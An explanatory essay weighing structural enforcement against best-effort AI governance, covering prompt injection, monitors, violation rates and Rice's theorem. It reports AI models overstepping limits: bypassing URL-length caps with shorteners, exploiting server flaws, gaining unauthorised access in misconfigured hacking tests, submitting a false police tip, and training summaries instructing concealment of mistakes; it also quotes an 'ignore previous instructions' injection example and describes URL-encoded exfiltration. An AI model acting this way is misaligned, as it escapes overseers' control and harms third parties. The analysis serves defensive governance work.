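# Can AI governance guarantee safety and compliance, or only promise best efforts?

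## What counts as a guarantee and what counts as best effort

AI governance is the work of setting rules for AI systems and getting the systems to follow them. The rules come from legislatures, regulators, standards bodies and the companies that build or use the systems. Methods for applying them range from an instruction in a language model's prompt to software that blocks forbidden actions. One school of thought holds that only rules built into the surrounding software come with a guarantee, and that everything else is best effort. Judging that claim requires defining both terms and specifying the kind of system they apply to.

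### Agents and their effects

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools. On its own, a language model only produces text, so developers wrap it in ordinary software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a list of tools such as a database query or an email function. When the model writes a request for a tool in the agreed format, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model picks its next step. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the same arrangement in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools.

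Nobody writes down the order of an AI agent's steps in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent preparing a quarterly report. The agent may read customer records, query financial databases, fetch competitors' data from the web, draw charts and email the result. It may follow a different sequence for the same task the next day.

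An effect is an action that changes or reaches something outside the model, such as sending an email or writing to a database. NIST asks only about agents that can make persistent changes outside the agent system. The wider definition is more useful for confidentiality, because fetching a web page may send data out without changing anything lasting. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent whose outgoing email passes through a filter for sensitive content. The agent queries a database, encodes the answer in the address of a web page, and requests that page, which sends the data out without passing through the email filter.

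Suppose a company runs an office agent that can read files, query the customer database, browse the web and send email. The agent's policy, the set of rules that determines which effects it may produce, has only one rule: unreleased financial results must not leave the company before a set date.

### Where the rule can go

The easiest place to put the rule is the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. The company adds a line telling the agent to keep the results inside until the date. Kaptein and colleagues grant that this instruction makes the agent less likely to break the rule, but if the agent tries to send the forbidden email anyway, nothing in the prompt stops it.

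Earlier, during training, a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it tends to decline requests to leak confidential material. The office company usually buys its model from someone else, so it inherits these tendencies and has limited ways to change them.

A monitor is software, often a second language model, that watches the agent's steps and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Some monitors estimate the probability of an upcoming violation and refer the case to a person. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) places these between strict enforcement and no checking, and notes that none of the research it covers compares them with strict enforcement on the same tasks.

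The remaining place is an enforcement layer, software outside the model that checks each proposed effect against the policy and either carries it out or blocks it. In the office, the model would never hold the mail server password. It would submit a draft, and the layer would check the recipient, the attachments and the calendar before sending anything.

The boundary between these categories is not always clear. McCann points out that a monitor with the authority to block effects is no longer just a monitor. Its classification then depends on how it makes decisions. If it is a language model, it still reads the text of the action it judges, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes, and that text may come from an attacker. NIST lists prompt engineering and tool restrictions together as system-level controls, but they provide very different levels of assurance. Removing an agent's email tool prevents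 it from sending email through that tool, whatever its prompt contains.

### Prompt injection

Well-meant instructions fail mainly because of prompt injection, which is text that an attacker puts in a document or web page and that an agent reads as instructions, against its user's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may act on the hidden line as a command.

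Prompt injection is possible because a language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, with no built-in division between instructions and information. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which engineers fixed by making the database treat user input strictly as data. David C doubts that an equivalent fix for language models will ever exist. He therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk (one that remains after all safeguards are in place) and advises designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

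An attacker could target the office agent by hiding white text on the white background of a supplier's web page, with instructions to attach the newest file in the finance folder and send it to a given address.

### The form of a guarantee

A structural guarantee is a property that holds in every run because of the way engineers built the system, given stated assumptions. Written out, it has the form: *in every run, X holds, provided A.*

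A trace is the sequence of actions in one run of a system. Kaptein and colleagues write it as a path P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where each step s records the action's type, input and output. In one trace, the office agent might open the draft results, look up a customer, fetch a web page and then email that customer. "Every run" means every trace that the system can produce while A is true. A single possible trace that violates X therefore refutes the guarantee, however improbable it is.

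Traces also matter because many violations do not show in any single action. Opening the draft results is fine, and so is emailing a customer. But an email sent after the results were opened might contain them, and only someone who knows the order of the two actions has reason to worry about that.

The company could plausibly get a guarantee that, in every run, no email with an attachment from the finance folder goes to an outside address before the release date. This guarantee depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook: every email passes through the enforcement layer, the layer's code is correct, the clock is right, and the layer recognises a finance file even after someone has copied or renamed it.

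The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the office agent, this includes the enforcement layer, the operating system beneath it, the clock and whatever stores the mail password. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on the component, whether or not the component is trustworthy. A major advantage of this design is that the language model can stay outside the trusted computing base. Even if an injected instruction fools the model, the enforcement layer will still block the email.

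*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people may rely on AI systems, points out that a safeguard can suppress only events that the system controls, and can base its decisions only on what it observes. The office layer can hold back the agent's email, but it can't stop an employee who reads the agent's summary on screen from telephoning a journalist.

Assumptions also come in different strengths. The gate for agent software in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) depends on every effect going through it, a condition known as complete mediation. Programmers can try to meet this condition by discipline, placing the gate at the one point where the software calls its tools. A scanning program can then search the code for calls that skip the gate, but it misses calls inside other companies' components, and the paper labels this check "best-effort". Alternatively, the operating system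 or network can block every route around the gate, but even that holds only for the channels it covers. So a guarantee may rest on an assumption that is itself only a best effort. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent that can write and run code might get around the checks in their own proposal, so nobody has proved their assumption that every action passes through those checks.

### Best effort as a rate

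The term "best effort" is already used in networking and contracts. Internet routers forward each packet if they can, with no guarantee that packets will arrive or stay in order, though most do arrive. In contracts, a "best efforts" clause generally obliges a party to try hard to achieve a result but not to guarantee it. Neither use implies poor quality.

In AI governance, best effort means a measure that makes violations less likely but does not exclude them. It is naturally described by a violation rate, and recent rates can be very low. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a standard prompt injection test of Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the preceding model, Opus 4.8. Rates also differ greatly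 between developers' models. Attacks on the most robust competitor in the comparison succeeded within fifteen attempts 16.5% of the time. Anthropic also tests whether models use off-limits files or passwords in a deliberately weakened test environment, and there too the rate has fallen but not to zero. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

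According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but it covers only those scenarios. If they were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attacks are not a random sample, because attackers look for whatever the testers left out.

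A small risk of violation per action also accumulates over many actions. If each action carries an independent probability p of a violation, the probability of at least one violation in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. McCann applies this to a monitor that covers 99% of the ways an agent can produce effects. The chance that at least one action went uncovered is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000.

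That calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the formula gives about a 3% chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts, but the measured figure is 2.0%. For Opus 4.8 it gives about 7%, and the measured figure is 5.5%. Some targets are probably harder than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one gain little. McCann's curve is therefore likely too steep for real systems, but its direction is right. An agent may take thousands of actions in a week, and the chance of a violation grows with the number of tries unless the rate is zero, as it is for a property that holds in every run.

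### Guaranteed what, and on what terms?

Neither term means much unless we specify what it applies to. "The agent is guaranteed safe" leaves both X and A unspecified. The office company could guarantee that its agent sends no email at all before the release date, but this would make the agent much less useful. It could guarantee that no finance attachment goes out by email, but the agent could still leak the results through the web-address trick or by mentioning a surprisingly good quarter in an email with no attachment. The company wants no information about the results to get out by any route, which is much harder to turn into a test that software can run. A low violation rate on this broad rule may well be more useful to the company than a perfect guarantee of a narrow one.

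*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses "certified" in only two senses and rules out reading it as safety in general. In the first sense, the system enforces a rule without exception, relative to fixed yes-or-no tests. If a classifier that is sometimes wrong decides whether an attachment is confidential, the system enforces the classifier's answers perfectly, including the mistaken ones. In the second sense, the system keeps the risk below a stated bound under stated statistical assumptions. This is also a guarantee, but it limits the rate of violations and so permits some.

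A best-effort claim also needs to specify what the failure is less likely than, against which attacks, and over how many tries. For example, Opus 5's figures of 0.2% and 2.0% both describe the same model in the same test.

### What a model says and what it does

Many of the rules people want for AI concern only what it says. In September 2026, Anthropic reported how its model Fable 5.1 handled long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of them without a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), and in 94% with the default instructions of Anthropic's own chat service. Both figures have wide margins of error, but the improvement is large, and it came from written instructions, a simple form of best effort. An enforcement layer could have done little, because the model was using no tools and the harm or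 help lay in the meaning of its replies.

McCann distinguishes governing what a model says from governing what a system does, and claims structural guarantees only for the latter. The office rule mostly governs what the system does. The same summary of the unreleased results is proper work if it goes to the finance director and a breach if it goes to an outside investor. But the distinction is less clear than McCann suggests. Sending an email is an action, yet a company that wants to allow some emails and block others may have to judge what they say.

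Enforcing a rule also doesn't ensure that the rule is right. McCann states that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. Security engineers have long called a mechanism that checks every access a reference monitor. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) observes that such a monitor takes its policy as an input and does not determine which approvals or evidence an action should require. Suppose the board moves the announcement from the 3rd of the month to the 10th and nobody updates the setting. From the 3rd, a week before the announcement, the enforcement layer will let through every email that contains the results, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

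## The argument that instructions, training and monitoring cannot guarantee compliance

The most developed argument for relying on enforcement comes from McCann, who works for Mashin, a company that builds the kind of system the argument recommends. That commercial interest is a reason to check the argument's steps carefully, and anyone can check most of them because they don't depend on private data.

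### Two boundaries

McCann begins with two boundaries. The expressiveness boundary encloses all the effects a system can produce, given its programming language, tools and network connections. The governance boundary encloses the effects that the organisation's rules, checks and monitors cover. Usually one team sets the first by connecting tools, and another team sets the second by writing policies on its own schedule. Nothing in this process makes the two boundaries coincide.

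When the effects a system can produce don't match the effects its rules cover, the system can do some things that no rule addresses, and McCann expects incidents to come from these ungoverned capabilities. Other rules will address effects the system cannot produce, which McCann calls governance theatre. In McCann's example, a filter on an agent's emails searches subject lines for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any. McCann allows that such rules may satisfy a regulator or prepare for a future feature, but they prevent nothing, and a long list of them can make a system look better covered than it is.

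Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, because a web server can do roughly the same things every day until someone updates its code. An agent can combine its tools, so its capabilities grow much faster than its tool list. Ten tools allow 100 two-step sequences and 10,000 four-step ones, but someone who writes one rule per tool has considered only ten cases. Adding another filter helps a little, though McCann argues, without offering measurements, that each extra layer costs more and catches less than the one before.

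Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real mismatch between the two boundaries. An outside partner built tests of hacking skill and told Claude models in the instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and in four cases a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The people who wrote the instructions had planned for a system with fewer capabilities than the one they were running.

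McCann proposes separating computing from acting. A program may only write a description of an effect, called a directive, and a single boundary reads each directive and then performs or rejects it. Since the program has no other way to act, governance covers every effect it can produce. McCann calls this coterminous governance, and also requires that the system can still express all the computations it exists to perform. Otherwise, a system that could do nothing would pass. McCann reports machine-checked proofs that Mashin's design meets both requirements.

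### Covering an action is not the same as recognising a leak

McCann uses this design to answer the web-address leak, in which an agent hides data in the address of a page it requests. The request becomes a directive like any other, and the boundary checks whether the agent has the capability it requires, which here is permission to fetch web pages. The agent has that permission, so the data leaves through a channel that governance fully covers.

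To stop the leak, the policy needs a test that distinguishes this request from harmless ones. It could allow only listed sites, or forbid browsing once the agent has read a confidential table, but either rule would hinder an agent whose job includes web research. A cap on the length of web addresses seems less restrictive, and a short address can't carry much data.

Models have already got around such caps by using URL shorteners, services that replace a long web address with a short one leading to the same page. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the use of these services among four kinds of unwanted behaviour. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic limits address length in some of its fetch tools to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks,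 and that several models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, got around the limit this way. Every short address satisfied the rule as written, so a boundary that checked all requests against the same rule would also have let them through.

### The compounding calculation

McCann's case against monitoring relies on the compounding formula. If each action has a 99% chance of being monitored, the chance that at least one of 100 actions is missed is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. That chance passes 50% at the 69th action.

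The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the actions as independent, and the 99% refers to pathways, the different ways the agent can produce effects. Suppose an agent has 100 pathways and the monitor misses one. If the agent uses them all equally often, 1% of its actions will be unmonitored. If it never uses the missed pathway, it can take a million actions and all of them will be monitored. But if its daily work depends on that pathway, some of its actions will go unmonitored from the first day. An attacker who knows about the gap will steer the agent into it, and the formula's figure will then be far too low.

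An unwatched action may also be harmless. Suppose one unwatched action in 1,000 breaks a rule. The chance that any given action is an unwatched violation is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The chance of at least one such violation is about 1% after 1,000 actions and about 63% after 100,000. That is much less worrying for a single task, but a company with fifty agents that each take 1,000 actions a week would take 2.6 million actions a year and should expect about 26 unseen violations.

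The same formula applies to an enforcement layer that checks every action but misclassifies some. If its policy relies on a classifier that misses one forbidden email in 100, misses accumulate even though the layer checks every email.

### What each mechanism changes

Kaptein and colleagues classify the common mechanisms by what they do to an agent's possible traces. Two of them are affiliated with their own vendor, Kyvvu. They define a policy as a function π(A, P, s*, Σ) that returns the probability that an agent's proposed next action s* would break a rule, given the agent's identity A, its trace so far P and a record Σ shared by all the organisation's agents. To enforce the policy, software must compute this probability before the action runs and be able to stop the action.

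A prompt computes no such score, so it can make forbidden traces less likely but leaves them all possible.

Training changes the same probabilities at an earlier stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. McCann objects that both methods make some outputs unlikely but none impossible, and that the self-criticism comes from the same fallible model.

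If any chance of failure ruled out a guarantee, ordinary software could not offer one either. Memory chips have a tiny chance of corrupting data, yet people still say that a database enforces its access rules. The difficulty with a trained model is that nobody knows its failure rate in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* concedes that testers cannot put a model in every environment it might meet.

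Where developers can measure a rate of misbehaviour, it often falls from one model to the next. OpenAI monitored summaries that its models wrote during training for their own later use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.15% of these contained instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about one-eighth of that, at 0.27%, but this still means that about one summary in 370 contained such instructions.

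Many agent frameworks also include guardrails, such as output filters and self-critique steps, that run inside the agent's own process. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write code could use that ability to skip them. They call compliance voluntary when the agent has to call the check, and enforced when every action has to go through the check before it can run. They argue that only enforced compliance supports a guarantee.

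A content filter outside the agent is harder to skip, but it usually examines one step at a time. It may detect a social security number in an email, but not that the agent read restricted deal data ten minutes before writing an innocent-looking message. McCann also uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of what programs can decide about other programs, to argue that no filter can catch every harmful text without also blocking harmless ones.

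Monitors that read logs after each step can detect violations but cannot prevent them. Sometimes a company has no alternative, for example when it rents an agent service that provides logs but no way to intervene. Monitoring can also be incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in an October 2026 securities filing that its monitoring does not reach every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. For example, Anthropic's first scan for the hacking-test incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January, only after coming across that set in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe.

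A monitor can also stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This prevents the attempts that the classifier flags, but it remains a best-effort safeguard against anything the classifier doesn't flag.

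Access control and human approval, two other mechanisms in the classification, are exceptions to the claim that everything short of a full enforcement layer only shifts probabilities. Access control lets an agent take some types of action and refuses the rest, so it strictly enforces a simple policy in which π is 0 for an allowed type and 1 for any other. But it usually ignores the trace, so it can't stop a leak that combines two permitted actions. Human approval can also stop an action outright, but a reviewer who has a long queue and a lot of context to read may approve almost anything.

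### An experiment with a bank's written policy

Compliance with written instructions can also depend on choices that seem unrelated to the rules. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested whether splitting a task among several agents changes how well they follow a policy. The agents played analysts at a simulated retail bank, checking customers' identities and looking for signs of money laundering. The policy had ten rules, and in the main experiment every agent's prompt included the full text of all ten.

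Li and Wang kept the tasks and tools the same and varied how they divided the work. In one design, a single agent handled the whole case. In another, the case went through intake, research and decision stages, and each stage received only the previous stage's written summary. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to subagents and saw only their reports. They did 626 runs, nearly all on 100 variants of five scenarios with two models, Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-4.1-mini.

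The main measure was how often a fact that mattered under the policy got lost after one agent had found it. The table covers cases in which the fact had to be passed on twice whenever the work was divided.

| Model | Single agent | Chain of stages | Coordinator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

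The single-agent figures are zero by design because a single agent hands nothing over. For Qwen the losses are large, and they caused both a missed check and an unnecessary escalation. In one scenario, a customer's company had a hidden owner whom the bank had to screen, but a summary left the owner out and nobody did the screening. In another, a customer shared a name with a politically exposed person (someone whose public position calls for extra checks) but had a different date of birth and nationality. When the summary dropped those details, the deciding agent escalated the innocent customer's case.

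These results need some caution because even the undivided agents were bad at the job. Only 8 of the 596 runs in the main experiment fully succeeded. Both models were also well behind the best available when the paper appeared in August 2026, and better models may write summaries good enough to make the problem minor. gpt-4.1-mini lost only one fact in each divided design, which is too few to show any difference between those designs. But the Qwen results do show that reorganising an agent system for convenience can greatly change the chance that it follows a policy, even when the policy's wording stays the same.

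Software could check all ten rules without a model's judgement, and Li and Wang scored each run by replaying it and testing every tool call. If the same tests had run before each call, they could have blocked some of the forbidden actions, but they could not have made an agent raise an alarm it failed to raise.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published cases involving stronger models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude models had used URL shorteners, run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

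An instruction can fail even when it clearly covers an action, because the model may misjudge what the action will do. In one evaluation, testers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted several times by mistake because it expected the button to lead to another confirmation page.

In another case, Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, under instructions that barred logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. On 18 July it sent a Philadelphia police website an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Submitting forms was an ungoverned capability in McCann's sense. The harm stayed small because the tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. The police learned of it only when Anthropic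 told them in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

Anthropic classed most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. For instance, when Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, it found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to finish the calculation there. Gaps in coverage therefore can't be treated as random, because an agent that looks for another route whenever a rule blocks it will find them more often than chance would suggest, even with no attacker involved. Kaptein and colleagues likewise warn that constraints can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated.

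In response, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic also built tools to detect and block such behaviour, and that these stopped every one of the reported cases in Anthropic's tests. That is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what those cases looked like. In November, Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reported that Anthropic had added real-time monitoring for web-search tests that still needed a connection.

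After prompts and training had failed, Anthropic removed the capability, a structural measure that supports McCann's view of what works. The misconfigured hacking tests show that "no internet access" is an assumption someone has to verify.

### Whether layers can be safe enough

Anthropic drew a broader conclusion from its cases than McCann would. It said that training alone may not prevent unintended actions, so developers need several layers of safeguards, including restricted access and continuous monitoring. Part of the case for layers is arithmetic. If 2% of attacks get past the model and a monitor catches 95% of those, 0.1% of attacks succeed. A further check that catches 90% of the remainder reduces this to 0.01%.

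These figures hold only if each layer stops attacks that got past the earlier layers as often as it stops any others. Layers built from similar language models may fail together, since a text that fools the agent may also fool the monitor. If one attack in 1,000 defeats every layer, adding more layers of the same kind won't bring the success rate below 0.1%. A simple check of a different kind, such as a list of permitted recipients, may then help more than another language-model monitor.

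Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure would cause. Kaptein and colleagues build this into their proposal for enforcement. They aim to get as much useful work as possible from an organisation's agents while keeping the expected number of tasks that violate policy below a budget B (0.1, for example). They don't set B at zero, because a system that blocked every task would meet that target and accomplish nothing.

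McCann concedes that combined layers of best-effort measures can be safe enough for many deployments, and calls them essential for governing what models say, but argues that they should be built on top of a structural guarantee. McCann stresses the difference between a small risk and none for systems in which a single failure is severe, such as those that handle financial transactions, medical decisions or infrastructure. However, McCann's claim of "zero residual risk by construction" is too strong. The design eliminates effects that nobody checked, but a payment to the wrong account can pass every check and still cause serious harm.

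McCann's strongest remaining point is that engineers have to build the enforcement boundary first and can add a better-trained model or a new filter later. If a system's components can reach databases and networks directly, engineers can't prove that every effect passes through a check, however many filters they add. McCann says most existing agent frameworks allow this direct access and would need a new architecture. A company that already runs such an agent can still remove capabilities it doesn't need. The office company, for example, could cut off its agent's web access until the results are public. That would close the web-address leak, but the agent couldn't do online research for a few weeks.

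## What undecidability does and does not rule out

McCann supports the case for enforcement with engineering arguments and with Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. McCann concludes from the theorem that no amount of work on filters and monitors can close the gap between what an agent can do and what its rules cover. The theorem is correct, but whether it supports that conclusion depends on what each safeguard has to decide.

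### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that none has.

To state Rice's theorem precisely, we number all the programs in a general-purpose language and write φᵢ for the function that program i computes. This function has no value on inputs where the program runs forever. A set C of programs is *extensional* if membership depends only on behaviour, meaning that whenever φᵢ = φⱼ, C contains both i and j or neither. It is *non-trivial* if it contains some programs but not all. Rice's theorem states that if C is extensional and non-trivial, the question "is i in C?" is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every i.

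The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. An algorithm can check whether a program is under 100 lines long or contains the word "send".

The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the office rule that unreleased results must not leave the company. To find out whether a program M stops on input w, we could write this program and give it to the checker:

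```
simulate M on input w, without sending anything
email the draft results to an outside address
```

The program breaks the rule if M stops and complies if M never stops, because then the second line never runs. A perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same argument works for any other non-trivial property, with a different second line.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong.

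If a program violates a ban on some action, anyone who runs it for long enough will see the violation, but no general procedure can confirm that a violation will never come. Confidentiality is harder to check. Pérez-Acle defines it as publishing the same output whatever the secret is, and proves that no procedure can confirm every leak and none can confirm every absence of a leak. If one run has published a figure and another hasn't, the second may just be slow, so the difference doesn't prove a leak. The office company's broad wish that no information about the results should get out by any route is close to this harder kind of rule.

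### From programs to requests

McCann models an agent's program as a function that maps each input to an output and a trace of effects. Whether the trace complies with a policy then depends only on the program's behaviour. If some programs comply and others don't, compliance is a non-trivial property, and no algorithm can decide it for every program.

McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, avoids the problem by checking each requested action instead of the program. A directive is a finite piece of data, and software can check whether it carries the required permission. This check always finishes because the policy is a finite list of rules, and each rule must return true or false for any directive. Whether an agent will always stay within its refund limit is undecidable for arbitrary programs, but checking a $480 refund request against a $500 limit takes one comparison. In a simulation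 of such an agent, 200 customer requests led to 847 directives. The software allowed 423, refused 312 and passed 112 to a person. Evaluating twenty rules took about a microsecond.

McCann grants that software can decide questions like these, calling this "trivially true". The hard part is designing the system so that every effect passes through the check. "No refund above the limit goes out" is then true of every program that could run behind the check. This makes the property trivial in Rice's sense, so the theorem no longer applies.

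### Exact verdicts, approximate verdicts and restricted languages

*The Two Boundaries* concludes from the theorem that no static analysis tool (one that examines a program without running it), runtime monitor or content filter can do its job in general. A month later, in *Intent-Driven Computing*, McCann stated the limit more carefully, writing that no analysis of behaviour can be sound, complete and decidable all at once for arbitrary programs. A sound analysis never approves a program that breaks the rule, a complete one approves every program that keeps it, and a decidable one always reaches an answer. This does not rule out a tool that gives up one of these properties or accepts only certain programs.

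Engineers often give up completeness. Linux's eBPF verifier allows small extension programs to run inside the core of the operating system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Type checkers in many programming languages also reject some harmless programs. A checker for an agent's scripts could reject any script containing an instruction to open a network connection, even if that instruction would never run. This would be sound as long as the language had no disguised way to open one.

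The number of harmless programs such a checker rejects depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions in a small test language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them under a rule banning a forbidden action, but under a confidentiality rule they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose correct answer was known. They made no mistakes on either rule. A cruder test accepted a tiny machine only if it did not contain the forbidden action. This test accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

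Every sound checker must miss some safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one. The program searches for evidence that the checker approves it, and opens the safe if it finds any. A sound checker can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe, and the checker has failed to approve something harmless. Nobody needs such a program in practice, however, and a trial run of 128 steps missed none of the known unsafe programs among 2.2 million random ones. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is adversarial rather than typical. This is reassuring about honest mistakes but less so about prompt injection, where an attacker may influence the script. A script written to do nothing unsafe until step 129 would pass the trial run. With a sound checker, the worst the attacker could cause is a rejection.

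Another option is to restrict the language so that programs can't contain loops or recursion. Every program then stops, and software can in principle follow every path through it. McCann accepts that compliance may be decidable in a restricted language, and that using one may be the right choice in some domains. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar proposal. It argues that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but that engineers can build aligned systems from operations already proved aligned, and should require those systems always to halt.

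Their proposal works only for properties that still hold when individually safe actions or agents are combined. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, warn that agents that are each provably safe can still behave unsafely as a group. The office agent's individually safe actions can also be unsafe in sequence, such as opening the draft results and then emailing a customer.

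A time limit also makes compliance decidable, because the checker can run the program until time is up. Real computers have finite memory, so every question about their behaviour is decidable too. But a decidable question can still take too long to answer. An agent with ten tools and 100 possible settings for each can take 1,000 different actions at every step, which gives 10¹⁵ sequences of five actions. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program for the whole time allowed. For any faster checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Franco and Gershenson find that when an agent's context, stored values and running time all have limits, deciding its safety is PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate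 amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe these have no fast general solution. Both results describe the worst case, so a typical agent may be much easier to check.

Rice's theorem also rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so somebody may still find a proof for any one program. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify a general AI as permanently safe, because the AI may rewrite itself, but accepts that one fixed system can be verified at one moment. A company needs to check only the system it has. If that system proposes a change to its own code, the company can refuse any change it can't verify. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a loss of generality, but the loss seems small for an office agent.

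### Monitors that wait for the request

According to McCann, a runtime monitor has no general way to tell whether a program is about to break a policy, unless the monitor handles only a restricted class of programs. This is true if the monitor has to predict the program's next action. A program can compute for an unlimited time before it acts, so predicting the action in general would require solving the halting problem.

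But a monitor that waits until the program requests an action doesn't need to predict what the program will do. It checks a finite request and a finite history, as McCann's own boundary does, so if the claim covered such monitors, it would also count against McCann's design. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule without blocking anything permitted, provided that every violation shows at a definite point and an algorithm can tell which histories are still acceptable. A daily cap on payments to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user has revoked access both meet these conditions. The monitor needs no information about the program, which could be arbitrarily complicated or written by an attacker.

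Requests to run another program are an important exception. Franco and Gershenson prove that no guardrail can block exactly those programs that behave like a given dangerous one. A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if it includes an interpreter, such as Python, that runs other programs. The agent can then request only approved tools and still run a dangerous program by passing it to the interpreter as data.

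Suppose the office agent asks to run report.py in Python. If Python can open its own network connections, approving the request means approving everything the script will do, and Rice's theorem applies in full. The remedy is to have the gate check each email or web request separately as the script attempts it. McCann's design does this automatically, because code in it can compute but can act only through directives. Franco and Gershenson's result would still hold there, since they count a program as dangerous for what it computes, but a dangerous computation is much less worrying when the script can't send the result anywhere.

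### Judging a single output

McCann's claim about content filters treats two different problems as one. Whether a program will ever produce a harmful text is a question about its behaviour, so Rice's theorem covers it. A filter has an easier task because it only has to classify one finished text. There are finitely many texts of up to 10,000 characters, so for any exact yes-or-no rule about them, a complete table of correct answers exists, although it would be far too large to write down. Many exact rules can be checked without a table. For example, software can find every 16-digit number in an email that passes the checksum used for payment cards.

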